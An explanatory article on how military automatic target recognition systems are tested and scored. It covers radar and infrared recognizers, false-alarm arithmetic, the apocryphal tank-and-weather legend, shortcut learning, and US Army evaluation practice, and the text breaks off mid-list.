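# Testing military automatic target recognition, and its lessons for AI assurance

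## How target recognizers work and how they are scored

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects military targets in radar, infrared, sonar or video data and classifies each one by type, such as a tank or a particular model of tank. Armed forces have built and tested these recognizers since the 1960s, and enough of that testing is public to show how a military checks whether a trained classifier works.

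The main benefit of a recognizer is speed. James Ratches of the US Army Research Laboratory reports in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011) that an operator with a recognizer can find targets in roughly a tenth of the time an operator alone needs. People were still better than the software at telling targets from clutter, which is everything in a scene that is not a target, but they could not get through the imagery fast enough. A recognizer on a drone also saves bandwidth, because the drone can send back only the suspected targets instead of the whole flight's video. Demand for recognizers continues. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes US Army research to put them on small drones for infantry squads, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army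 was asking industry for recognition tools to detect hazardous objects on the front lines.

In *aided* target recognition, the software marks a spot on the display and the operator decides what it is and what to do. Nobody reviews the output of a missile seeker in its last seconds of flight, so the missile flies at whatever object the software selects. *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005) lists anti-armour missile seekers and guided submunitions among the radars that already used ATR. An error in a seeker's software is an error by the weapon, but tests of aided recognition have to cover the software and the operator together, because a recognizer that scores well may still fail if the operator has switched it off.

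### How the images form, and why they vary

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes along a stretch of the flight path. Processing then combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives fine detail at long range. The brightness of each pixel represents the strength of the echo from one patch of ground. SAR works at night and through fog and cloud. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) includes a radar image of a golf course, with pixels about a foot across, in which the flagpole on the putting green is visible.

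A vehicle in a radar image appears as a scatter of bright points that changes with the viewing angle. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, gives two main causes. The first is geometry, since turning the turret or viewing the vehicle from another direction changes the projected shape. The second is interference. Echoes from surfaces within the same pixel reinforce or cancel each other, producing a grainy pattern called speckle, which changes when the angle shifts by a few degrees even if the shape hardly changes. The image also depends on how the crew has equipped and left the vehicle. A T-72 tank may carry rear fuel drums, towing cables, toolboxes and shovels, and its hatches may be open. Neural networks are still sensitive to viewing angle. The benchmark paper *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that changes in imaging angle alter a target's features more than changes in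 radar band or polarization do. On the same data, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured 83–89% accuracy at the downward viewing angles used in training and about 57% at angles 15 degrees away.

A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that objects themselves give off, so it too works in the dark. Its image shows how warm each part of the scene appears. Engines, exhausts and running gear warm up with use, while the hull's temperature changes with the sun and the weather. The same tank can therefore stand out at night, fade into the ground when the two reach the same temperature, and at other times break up into hot and cold patches with no clear outline. Ratches lists season, time of day, rain, and whether the vehicle is parked, moving or firing among the things that change its appearance. The background changes too, and a sun-warmed patch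 of earth can look like a vehicle. Recognizing targets is harder from the ground than from an aircraft, partly because ground-level clutter resembles targets more closely and partly because an aircraft's known altitude makes it easier to estimate an object's distance, and therefore its size.

### One image through the chain

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage recognizer to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. That system is a good example because Novak and colleagues published results for every stage.

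The first stage, the *prescreener*, goes over the whole image quickly and at reduced resolution, looking for pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings. For each pixel of brightness *X* it takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of 80 cells in a frame around it, leaving a gap so that the target's own pixels do not enter the estimate. It flags the pixel if

(*X* − *μ*) / *σ* > *K*,

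where *K* is a fixed threshold. Engineers call this a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, since for clutter with a bell-curve distribution a given *K* produces the same rate of false alarms everywhere. Clutter in high-resolution radar images does not usually follow a bell curve, so in practice the rate drifts. The prescreener groups neighbouring flagged pixels and cuts out a square 120 feet on a side around each group. Such a cut-out is a *chip*.

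The *discriminator* then works on the chips at full resolution. It finds the object's position and heading by sliding and rotating a target-sized rectangle to enclose as much radar energy as possible. It then computes three texture measures: how much the brightness varies, how the brightest points are distributed in space, and what share of the total power comes from the brightest 5% of points. Unlike trees, vehicles tend to concentrate their power in a few very bright points. This stage therefore discards most natural clutter, but most buildings and bridges get through.

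The *classifier* compares each surviving chip with stored templates, which show a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer in 72 views each. If no template matches with a correlation of at least 0.7, the classifier labels the object as clutter. Otherwise it assigns the object the vehicle type of the best match. The test used 5 km² of clutter and 339 target images, 162 of them showing vehicles under radar camouflage.

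| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Uncamouflaged targets detected | Camouflaged targets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The scores for uncamouflaged targets are perfect because the engineers trained the system on those targets and set its thresholds to miss none of them, so only the camouflaged column is a real test. The last false alarm figure, 0.3 per km², rests on only one or two false reports over 5 km². The scores also depend on the sensor as well as the software. When Novak and colleagues used one polarization of the radar wave instead of a combination of three, with false alarms held equal, the final detection rate for camouflaged targets dropped from 70% to 24%.

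Neural networks, which learn the features and the classes together from labelled images, have since replaced the hand-picked textures and templates in most research. But many published tests give the network ready-made, single-vehicle image chips, and so skip the search through a wide scene where vehicles fill a tiny fraction of the pixels. These tests don't measure false alarms over open country.

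### Counting detections and false alarms

Scoring starts from *ground truth*, the recorded facts about what was in the scene. Satellite positioning on each test vehicle can record its location but not which pixels it occupies in the image, so analysts mark those by eye. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook on ATR, therefore calls the result expert opinion rather than ground truth. Testers must also agree on how close a reported target must be to a real one to count as a hit, and on how to treat awkward cases, such as the civilian version of a military truck.

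The *probability of detection* is the share of real targets that the recognizer reports. A recognizer that flagged every pixel would score 100%, so testers also measure the *false alarm rate*, which is the number of false reports per unit of area, angle or time. They normally use square kilometres for sensors that look down, and square degrees of view for sensors that look forward, because a forward view extends to the horizon and covers no definite area. In video, one rock can set off thirty false alarms a second, and testers must decide whether to count those as thirty errors or one.

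Most recognizers attach a confidence score to each report, and the user picks the threshold above which reports count. Lowering the threshold detects more real targets but also produces more false alarms. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a term from early radar work) plots detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. According to Ratches, the Army's night vision laboratory drew the curve by sorting all the reports by confidence, checking each against ground truth from the highest down, and plotting the running totals. A curve that lies higher and further to the left is better. If two curves cross, which recognizer is better depends on how many false alarms the user will accept.

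### Counting confusions between types

A *confusion matrix* is a table that compares the true target types with the types the recognizer reported. The example below uses made-up numbers. Its last row is for *confusers*, objects that resemble a target but are not on the target list. Testers put them in the scene on purpose, and the recognizer should report them as unknown.

| True object | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as unknown |
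|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (100) | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Truck (100) | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Bulldozer, a confuser (50) | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The recognizer correctly identifies 85% of the tanks. But it reports "tank" 120 times, and only 85 of those objects are tanks, so an operator can expect a "tank" report to be correct about 71% of the time. The same outputs give an overall accuracy of 82.5% if the testers count only tanks and trucks, and 74% if they include the bulldozers.

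In the Lincoln Laboratory test, the classifier accepted only 70% of the camouflaged vehicles as targets and got the type right for 85% of those, so the chain as a whole found and correctly named about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles. Readers of a classification score need to know whether it covers all the vehicles or only the accepted ones.

### When targets are rare

In an illustrative case, an aircraft searches 1,000 km² that contain 20 targets. Its recognizer detects 90% of the targets and raises 0.3 false alarms per km². Lincoln Laboratory reached that false alarm rate, but the other numbers are invented.

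- Real targets reported: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- False alarms: 0.3 × 1,000 = 300
- Share of reports that are real: 18 / 318, or about 6%

The recognizer in this example finds nine targets in ten, but 94% of its reports are false. Perfect detection would add only two real reports to the 318. The share of real reports depends mainly on the false alarm rate relative to the density of targets. If *P* is the probability of detection, *d* the number of targets per km² and *F* the number of false alarms per km², that share is *Pd* / (*Pd* + *F*). For half the reports to be real, *F* would have to fall to 0.018, about a seventeenth of its present value.

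Machine-learning researchers call that share *precision*, and it depends on how many targets the test data contain. Much recent work on detection reports average precision, which is precision averaged over different detection rates. SSDD, a common benchmark of radar ship images, has about two ships per image, according to the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Most stretches of sea have far fewer, so a recognizer's precision would be lower there even if nothing else changed.

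Ratches writes that false alarms in ground combat can be so frequent that the operator turns the recognizer off, and that a crew that fires at a false target gives away its own position. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to prove. *Definitions and Performance Measures* estimates that verifying a rate of 0.001 per km² would require ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is not feasible. Testers also cannot easily correct for an unusually easy or hard background, because nobody has found a satisfactory measure of clutter. Software that measured how target-like the clutter is would have to distinguish clutter from targets, which would make it a recognizer itself.

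### What a score covers

*Operating conditions* are the state of the target, the sensor and the environment when testers collect data, such as the vehicle's fittings, the viewing angle, the weather and the terrain. Testers group images by condition and score each group separately. They may also test under *extended operating conditions*, which they deliberately make different from those of the training data, as the US program MSTAR did in the 1990s. Dudgeon objects to talk of "the ATR problem" in the singular because conditions can vary so widely. In 1998, template matching could already give good results for a known vehicle against a uniform background, but recognizing a half-hidden vehicle among man-made objects was a different and much harder task.

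*Sequestered data* are test data that the developer may not see. They guard against a recognizer that works well only on the test images, but they become less effective if a developer can take the same test repeatedly. Collecting new data is expensive because it may involve renting a test range and foreign military vehicles and paying for drivers and sensor flight hours. Simulated images are cheaper, but when Army researchers compared them with real ones, detection rates were similar and false alarm rates were very different, probably because the simulated backgrounds lacked the features that fool a recognizer in real images.

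*Developmental testing* is meant to find faults during design so that engineers can fix them. In *operational testing*, real users try the system in realistic conditions before it is fielded. This can expose problems that a curated set of images leaves out, such as dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor, a vibrating aircraft, or an enemy who has started to use decoys.

All these precautions exist because a score describes only the data on which testers measured it. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a measured probability of detection predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data, and the same is true of any error bars around it. Dudgeon points out that running a recognizer over even large data sets may reveal little about situations the data do not include. No test can include every condition, so someone has to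 choose a sample, and Ratches calls that choice a regular "bone of contention" between the government's evaluators and the companies whose products they are judging.

*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. Scores are part of the evidence, and the argument has to show that they apply to that use. Showing this would have taken some work in the Lincoln Laboratory case, because the system belonged to a weapons program aimed at mobile targets such as Scud missile launchers, while the test data showed tanks, personnel carriers and howitzers, all from a single downward angle of 22.5 degrees.

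## The tank detector that supposedly learned the weather

The best-known failure of a target recognizer probably never happened. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

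Yudkowsky added that he had never tracked down an original source. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects some twenty versions of the story and concludes that the event, as people usually tell it, did not happen. There is much better evidence that failures of this kind occur.

### Versions that disagree

Almost every detail of the story varies between tellings. In most versions the network sorts tanks from empty woods, but in others it sorts American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs. In *Neural Network Follies* (1998), Neil Fraser wrote that the tanks were photographed under cloud. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012), which presents the story as fact, describes tanks photographed in sunshine. Blay Whitby, in a 2012 introduction to AI, blamed the angle of the shadows, saying that the army used the range in the morning and the photographer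 came back after lunch to take the empty scenes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. Depending on the version, the researchers discover the error within hours, after a Pentagon test, or during a failed demonstration to military visitors.

The versions disagree about what went wrong. In some, the network fails on held-out photographs from the original collection because of *overfitting*, which means it has memorized its training examples. In others, it passes that test but fails on photographs from elsewhere because it has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that separates the classes in one data set but is not part of the target. Branwen points out that many tellers confuse the two. The difference matters to testers because held-out photographs expose overfitting but may not expose a shortcut.

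Retelling has also given the story what looks like an official record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, listed it as incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The database's page on the *United States Government* lists that government as developer and deployer, and dates the event to 20 September 2011, the same day someone posted an online comment calling the story "probably apocryphal". The database's editors described the story as potentially apocryphal, and in 2022 the database listed it among former incidents that they had reclassified.

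### The earliest tellings

The earliest telling that Branwen found is in a BBC television documentary broadcast in November 1991, and it appears to come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research. Dreyfus published the story twice the next year. In a paper with his brother Stuart, he introduced it as "the legend of" an early neural network project. His book *What Computers Still Can't Do* uses nearly the same wording but omits "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed in *Detecting Tanks*. Neither text gives a source, and the book's 1972 edition does not contain the story. Some people remember hearing it before 1991, including one who remembers a version about pigeons from 1984.

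The story may go back further, to a remark from the audience at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that he was the source. He said that about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, a speaker had described a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin had replied that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anybody ever checked. Branwen theorizes that listeners passed the remark on as a finding, and that later tellers invented the rest, including how the army found out.

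### The study nearest to the story

Branwen suspects that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at the electronics company Philco-Ford in 1962–63. They published their method in 1964 as *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*. The date is about right, but Fredkin remembered a random net and two pictures of one field. Kanal and Randall used many photographs and calculated their network's weights from statistics, so Fredkin may well have heard somebody else.

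Their network was tiny. According to Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, it worked in three steps:

1. The program shrank each photograph to 32 × 32 pixels, applied a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and reduced the result to pure black and white.
2. Twenty-four units each took a weighted sum of pixels and output 1 if the sum passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Kanal and Randall set the weights by linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two groups of examples.
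3. A final unit combined the 24 outputs into one answer, tank or no tank.

Liu writes that the final unit learned its weights by repeated correction, but Kanal recalled in 1991 that the team had estimated the weights at every level statistically. He also recalled that each first-layer unit took its input from its own patch of the image, and that the patches overlapped.

The number of photographs is similar to the number in the legend, but their content fits the legend badly. Branwen observes that the aircraft seem to have flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting looks similar throughout, perhaps because the researchers controlled it. The Laplace filter also removes overall brightness. For a pixel of brightness *x* with neighbours *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a simple version computes 4*x* − (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount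 adds four times that amount and subtracts it again, so the result stays the same. In a 1962 report, Kanal and other colleagues gave this as an advantage of the filter.

Branwen's introduction goes further and states that the study "could not have" suffered from the legend's fault. That is a little too strong, because sunlight also casts sharp-edged shadows, and a Laplace filter keeps edges. The even lighting is better evidence than the filter that the study avoided the fault, and Branwen is more careful when discussing the lighting.

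Engineers of the period knew that they had to test a recognizer separately from designing it. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), from Bell Laboratories, treats the two as distinct processes. A 1968 paper by Harley, Kanal and Randall, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), describes the Philco group's own practice. The group used one sample of targets to set the weights of the first layer and an independent sample for the second, and they wanted further independent samples for the test. Their graph of scores shows why independent samples mattered, since the recognizer did visibly better on the samples they had designed it with.

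Harley and colleagues also concluded that published accuracy scores of 90%, 95% or even 99.9% more often than not show that a technique is unsuitable. In their example, a single aerial photograph contains a million positions, and at each one the machine must consider 60 orientations and 100 target types, which gives six billion chances of a false alarm. They wanted no more than one false alarm per 100 photographs, so the probability of error for each decision had to be less than two in a trillion. At 99.9% accuracy, the machine would make about six million errors per photograph.

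Kanal wrote in 1991 that the tank project's method "worked well enough in practice" for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports. He was recalling his own work and gave no detection rate, but he remembered the project as a success. The promised money then went to a group working on optical filtering instead.

No one has found a primary record of the alleged failure. Branwen and several others searched for more than five years and found only writers citing one another. The classified reports could describe a failure that Kanal left out, but nothing suggests that they do. Records of other work on screening images by computer do survive. The declassified *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, for example, has chapters on its experiments and their results.

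### Why a random split hides the fault

The fault in the legend can arise whenever all the target images come from one collection session and all the empty ones come from another. Anything that differs between the sessions then predicts the label. That could be the weather, but it could equally be the camera setting, the season, the film or the tyre tracks on the ground. Training on these images does not favour the tank over the other cues. A cloudy sky may well be easier to learn, because it changes every pixel while a half-hidden tank changes only a few.

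Suppose a team photographs 100 tanks on a cloudy day and 100 empty scenes on a sunny day. Each photograph's average brightness follows a bell curve centered on 90 for the cloudy day and 130 for the sunny day, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A network that labels a photograph "tank" based only on whether its brightness is below 110 will be right about 98% of the time, because 110 is two standard deviations from the center of each curve. The table shows how that network would score on three sets of 100 test photographs.

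| Test photographs | Tanks detected | Empty scenes reported as tanks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of the original set | 49 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 98% |
| New set, half of each kind in each weather | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| New set, tanks in sun and empty scenes under cloud | 1 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 2% |

A random split puts photographs from both days into both the training and test halves. Cloud coincides with tanks in both, so the shortcut of detecting cloud scores equally well on each. Taking 10,000 photographs on the same two days would only make the misleading 98% figure more precise.

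Sequestering the test data does not help either. In Fraser's version, the scientists lock half of the photographs in a vault before they train the network, but those photographs come from the same two days as the training photographs.

The same problem undermines calculations of sample size. Harley and colleagues worked out that a recognizer must detect 59 targets in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 95% of them. A recognizer with a true rate of 95% would do this less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. If it misses one target, the test needs 93 in total. The calculation assumes that each photograph is an independent draw from the conditions in which the army will use the recognizer. Photographs of 59 tanks taken on one cloudy afternoon don't meet that assumption, because they all show the same weather.

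The usual remedy is to split the photographs by session, so that the test set comes from days not used in training. That is impossible in this example, because holding out the cloudy day would leave no tanks to train on. No split of those 200 photographs can reveal the fault, so the team has to take more. It should photograph scenes with and without tanks on every day, in random order, and then hold out whole days for the test. The test would still miss any reliance on a cue that all the days share, such as the look of one particular test range.

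### Where the failure did happen

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich has described making this mistake. His project photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. The vials were in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier scored surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich advised always randomizing, even without knowing what one is controlling for.

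Minsky named no laboratory in his tank story, but he also had a first-hand case, which is better evidence. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that the notes in one bottom corner differed between the two sets. The friend confirmed that the machine was relying on that corner.

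More recent experiments have tested the effect deliberately. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network given only a 20 × 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each picture in a set of face photographs. The network still classified these squares of background far more accurately than chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network correctly identified which data set a photograph came from 84.7% of the time. People did much worse, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. Looking through the pictures, as Minsky did, is therefore not a reliable way to find a shortcut. A surer method is to plant a shortcut in the training data and then test the network on data without it. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) does this with training sets of bright dogs and dark cats, or the reverse,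 and a test set without that link between colour and animal. Researchers have also measured background shortcuts in the public MSTAR radar images of vehicles.

Branwen accepts that the problem is real but thinks the legend exaggerates it. Developers now routinely standardize brightness, randomly alter training images and start from networks already trained on large, varied collections, all of which make a detector that relies only on brightness unlikely. Branwen also cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious but not total loss, when they applied it to another data set.

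These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would fail exactly as in the story, but they are less reassuring about shortcuts in general. Standardizing brightness would not have removed Dietterich's bubbles, and a recognizer that loses a third of its accuracy in new conditions is harder to catch than one that stops working. Branwen also argues that the problem limits itself, because a system's mistakes in use become new training examples. This works only if someone sees and labels the mistakes. An operator who reviews every report can do that, but when a missile seeker picks the wrong object, there may be no image for anyone to label.

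## US Army infrared recognizers in the laboratory and on the Comanche helicopter

By the early 1980s, the US Army had a laboratory to test target recognizers before accepting them, whereas in the tank legend it learns that its recognizer is worthless only after the researchers hand it over. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviews ten years of this work and reports that the Army had evaluated more than 75 recognizers. Almost every processor that the Defense Department developed went at least once through the evaluation center at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, part of the Army's night vision laboratory. Because some developers treated their designs as trade secrets and much of the data was classified, the public results describe types of software and give no scores for named products.

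### A model landscape

An infrared field test is impossible to repeat exactly because the sun moves, the ground cools and engines warm up. A recognizer that scores better in June than it did in March may only have had easier conditions. To avoid this problem, the laboratory at Fort Belvoir used a terrain board, a model landscape at a scale of 400 to 1, on which a seven-metre tank is 17.5 millimetres long. Model tanks have no warm engines, so the makers painted the targets, rocks and trees by hand to imitate how real ones look through a thermal camera. A television camera filmed the board in reflected light. The laboratory then swapped black and white in the video to make it look like thermal imagery, and fed the frames to recognizers designed for real thermal cameras.

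The board let testers lower a target's contrast or move the camera further away while keeping everything else the same. They could also recreate an old scene years later and run new software on it, so any improvement in the score came from the software. Recorded field images can be replayed too, but testers can't go back and record the same scene with only the tank's temperature changed.

Developers trained their recognizers on one set of images, and the Army tested the recognizers on images it had withheld from the developers. The evaluators drew an error box around each real target and counted a report as a detection if it fell inside the box. They also measured *consistency* by running a recognizer on successive frames of an unchanged scene, which differed only in noise, and recording how often its output was the same.

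The tests distinguished between finding a target and naming it. The definitions came from John Johnson's work on human eyesight in the 1950s, which measured the detail a person needs in pairs of light and dark lines across the target's smallest dimension. One pair was enough to detect an object, four to recognize it as a tank rather than a personnel carrier, and eight to identify the exact model. The Army's easier naming test had three possible answers (an M60 tank, an M113 armoured personnel carrier or an M35 truck), and the harder one had eight.

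The board gave a baseline for tracking progress and comparing algorithms, but Ratches and colleagues caution that it was never meant to measure a recognizer's absolute performance. That caution applies to all the board's figures, especially its false alarm rates, because false alarms come from the background and the board's background was painted.

### Two generations of software

The recognizers of the early 1980s worked from outlines. They searched for a patch that contrasted with its surroundings, traced the edges, joined them into a closed line and filled it in to make a silhouette. They then measured features such as the perimeter and the ratio of height to length, and a statistical classifier compared these measurements with the values for known targets. Designers chose which features to measure by intuition. Every step after the tracing depended on the outline, which a bush in front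 of the hull or a cold patch on its side could spoil.

In government tests, these systems detected at most 70% of targets in low clutter. They recognized targets little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time on the three-type test. False alarm rates were unacceptable in all but the emptiest scenes, and performance fell significantly on targets or in conditions outside the training set.

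A second generation of recognizers, from the late 1980s, no longer used the target's outline. They marked every region of about the right size that stood out from its surroundings. After adjusting for the target's distance and orientation, they matched the region's contents against stored templates, much as Lincoln Laboratory's radar classifier did. Detection rose to about 80% in low to medium clutter, and the ability to name the target improved even more, but false alarm rates were still high.

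The Army's chart of this progress compares results from different tests. In 1984 and 1986 the evaluators used scenes without clutter because the recognizers of the day raised so many false alarms. From 1988 they included clutter. The later software therefore did better on a harder test, so the chart probably understates the improvement. But the most important comparison, between the two generations, did not use the identical scenes that the board was supposed to provide.

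One experiment shows how misleading a detection rate can be by itself. The laboratory ran eight recognizers on targets of varying faintness, measured by the signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (target brightness − local background brightness) / camera noise

For all eight algorithms, the share of targets detected rose steeply and then levelled off at a ratio of around five. The algorithms had little in common, and nobody could explain why they shared this limit. The best algorithms, those with the fewest false alarms when detecting about 80% of targets, had detection rates that fell abruptly at ratios below four or five. Others still detected fainter targets, but only because someone had lowered their thresholds. They also raised many more false alarms, so a buyer who looked only at the detection curves would have chosen the wrong recognizers.

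In a test of a template matcher that stored ten targets, clutter reduced the best achievable detection rate by up to 40%. In heavy clutter, the software did worse at both low and high resolution than at resolutions in between. Ratches and colleagues attributed the drop at high resolution to the extra detail, which made it harder for the software to tell where the target ended and the next object began.

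### People and recognizers on the same images

C. P. Walters of the night vision laboratory gave the same images, which had fairly light clutter, to people and to a range of recognizers. The table gives the mean for each group, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. The last two rows count only targets that the person or recognizer had already detected.

| Measure | Recognizers | People |
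|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.688 (0.604–0.869) | 0.683 (0.520–0.833) |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.195 (3.532–13.323) | 0.234 (0.017–0.900) |
| Correct type out of three | 0.705 (0.541–0.732) | 0.663 (0.343–0.798) |
| Correct type out of eight | 0.289 (0.268–0.353) | 0.586 (0.298–0.814) |

People and machines found the same share of the targets, but the machines raised 35 times as many false alarms. Even the recognizer with the fewest false alarms raised about four times as many as the person with the most. At the average rates, the software would mark about 164 false targets in a strip of landscape 10 degrees wide and 2 degrees high, while a person searching by eye would report about five.

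The people were better than the machines at telling targets from background. They detected as many targets with fewer false alarms, which caution alone would not explain. In earlier experiments, researchers had kept false alarms low by telling observers to respond only when they were sure, but that kind of caution also reduces detections.

The recognizers did slightly better than people on the three-type test. With eight types to choose from, the recognizers were right 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and people were right twice as often as the recognizers. Multiplying the averages suggests that people found and correctly named roughly 40% of all the targets, and the recognizers roughly 20%.

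The confusion matrix gives more detail. Shown an M60 tank, the eight-type recognizers called it an M60 17% of the time and an M163, an anti-aircraft gun on a tracked carrier, 19% of the time. People got the M60 right 77% of the time. People did worst on the M163, which they mistook for an M2 Bradley fighting vehicle in a quarter of cases. The machines hardly ever made that mistake, but they called the M163 a Humvee 23% of the time, against 4% for people. Ratches and colleagues suggest that people and machines may have been using different features of the target. (The people's scores in this matrix average 71% over the eight vehicles, well above the 59% in the overall results, so the two tables probably weight the observers or the images differently.)

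This experiment has two limits. The people had to name a vehicle every time and could not answer "don't know", so the results do not show whether they could tell when they were likely to be wrong. Walters also compared people with software, although the Army wanted people to use the software. In 1997 the Army had no formal measure of how much people gained from using it.

The most promising way to reduce false alarms was to add a second sensor. A radar or laser that measures distance lets the software reject anything too large or too small to be a vehicle at that range. When the Army flew a thermal camera with a laser and a radar over desert, combining the thermal image with either one cut false alarms almost tenfold. Adding the radar also greatly reduced false alarms in a second trial, over farmland and woods. Nobody had predicted an improvement of that size. But even if the average false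 alarm rate in Walters's test were cut tenfold, it would still be about three and a half times the human rate.

### Clutter without a number

For almost all of these results, trained observers rated the clutter by eye as low, medium or high. The Army wanted a numerical measure instead, so that it could predict how a recognizer would perform in places where it had not been tested. Several groups proposed measures. One divided the target's contrast with its background by the variation in brightness across the clutter, and it had limited success. Another described the scene's texture by counting how often different shades of grey occur next to each other. Attempts based on information theory also failed.

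Ratches and colleagues use the American desert to show why clutter is hard to measure. In a thermal image, a cactus looks like a standing man, so the desert is full of clutter for someone searching for people. It has almost none for someone searching for trucks, because hardly anything there looks like a vehicle. Any clutter measure that ignores the target must give both searches the same score. They suggest sliding a picture of the target across the scene and recording how well it matches at each point. This would take the target into account, but it would be little help in assessing a recognizer that does not match templates.

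Evaluators typically decide whether a recognizer is good enough for a weapon by comparing its measured ROC curve with the curve that the weapon's requirements specify. The measured curve depends on how hard the test scenes are, and without a measure of clutter nobody can show that those scenes are as hard as the battlefield, or as hard as the scenes that another laboratory calls "medium". Ratches (2011) still counted a reliable measure of clutter among the field's greatest unmet challenges. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, McGinnis and colleagues, 2016) still argued for models that would predict the probability of each answer from the operating conditions.

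### Real and simulated backgrounds

A laboratory can try to create artificial scenes when real ones are too varied to sample. By 1997 Fort Belvoir was well on the way to replacing its terrain board with a computer version, which could generate images for several kinds of sensor at once and vary the conditions without limit. Researchers apparently had some trust in the old board. Ratches and colleagues reported that, in a number of experiments, recognizers performed statistically the same on images of the board and on real thermal images with matching targets, distances and temperatures.

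Computer-generated images did not do as well. Walters, Hoover and Ratches (2000), in *Performance of an automatic target recognizer algorithm*, ran one recognizer on real images and on two synthetic versions. The detection rates matched, but the false alarm rates did not. Ratches later pointed out that simulated camera noise, like simulated backgrounds, can differ from the real thing.

The two findings may not conflict. They concern different ways of making images, and it is unclear whether "performance" in the 1997 claim included false alarms. If it covered only detection, the later result is consistent with it. Either way, the later result was a problem for the Army, because the simulation got detections right but false alarms wrong, and false alarms were where recognizers were weakest. An engineer who sets a threshold on such images will not know how often the recognizer will raise false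 alarms in the field.

Developers still use synthetic images because real ones are hard to get. *Deep learning for automatic target recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and Jackman, 2020) notes that infrared images of military vessels are sensitive, so developers often turn to synthetic environments for training. Radar researchers have trained recognizers on computed images of vehicles for similar reasons.

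### Who chooses the test images

Government evaluators and companies had substantive as well as tactical reasons to argue over test images. The evaluator has to stress the software enough for soldiers to trust it afterwards. The developer has to know in advance what conditions the software is supposed to handle, and can reasonably object to a test full of surprises. Both sides also knew how much depended on which images were chosen. Zelnio, Garber and colleagues (1997) argued that recognition was a solved problem only where the training images fully represented the test conditions. If that is right, whoever picks the test images strongly influences the score. A numerical measure of clutter might have settled some of these disputes, but none existed.

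Realistic images of military targets were usually classified, as were the details of the sensors that took them, so universities with foreign students could not use the images. Academic researchers worked instead with civilian vehicles on American highways, and Ratches thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from those to combat. The government eventually released more than 300 gigabytes of unclassified images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people for several hundred dollars. Ratches welcomed the release as a significant step, but it was one data set covering one scenario.

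The Defense Department also tried to standardize the tests themselves. In November 2000 a senior official chartered the ATR Working Group to write guidelines for shared "problem sets". Merle, Reynolds and colleagues (2002), in *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments*, describe what such a set should contain. It packages images of targets and clutter with ground truth, a list of required experiments and a fixed method of analysis. It also states which operating conditions the images cover. The data come in separate portions:

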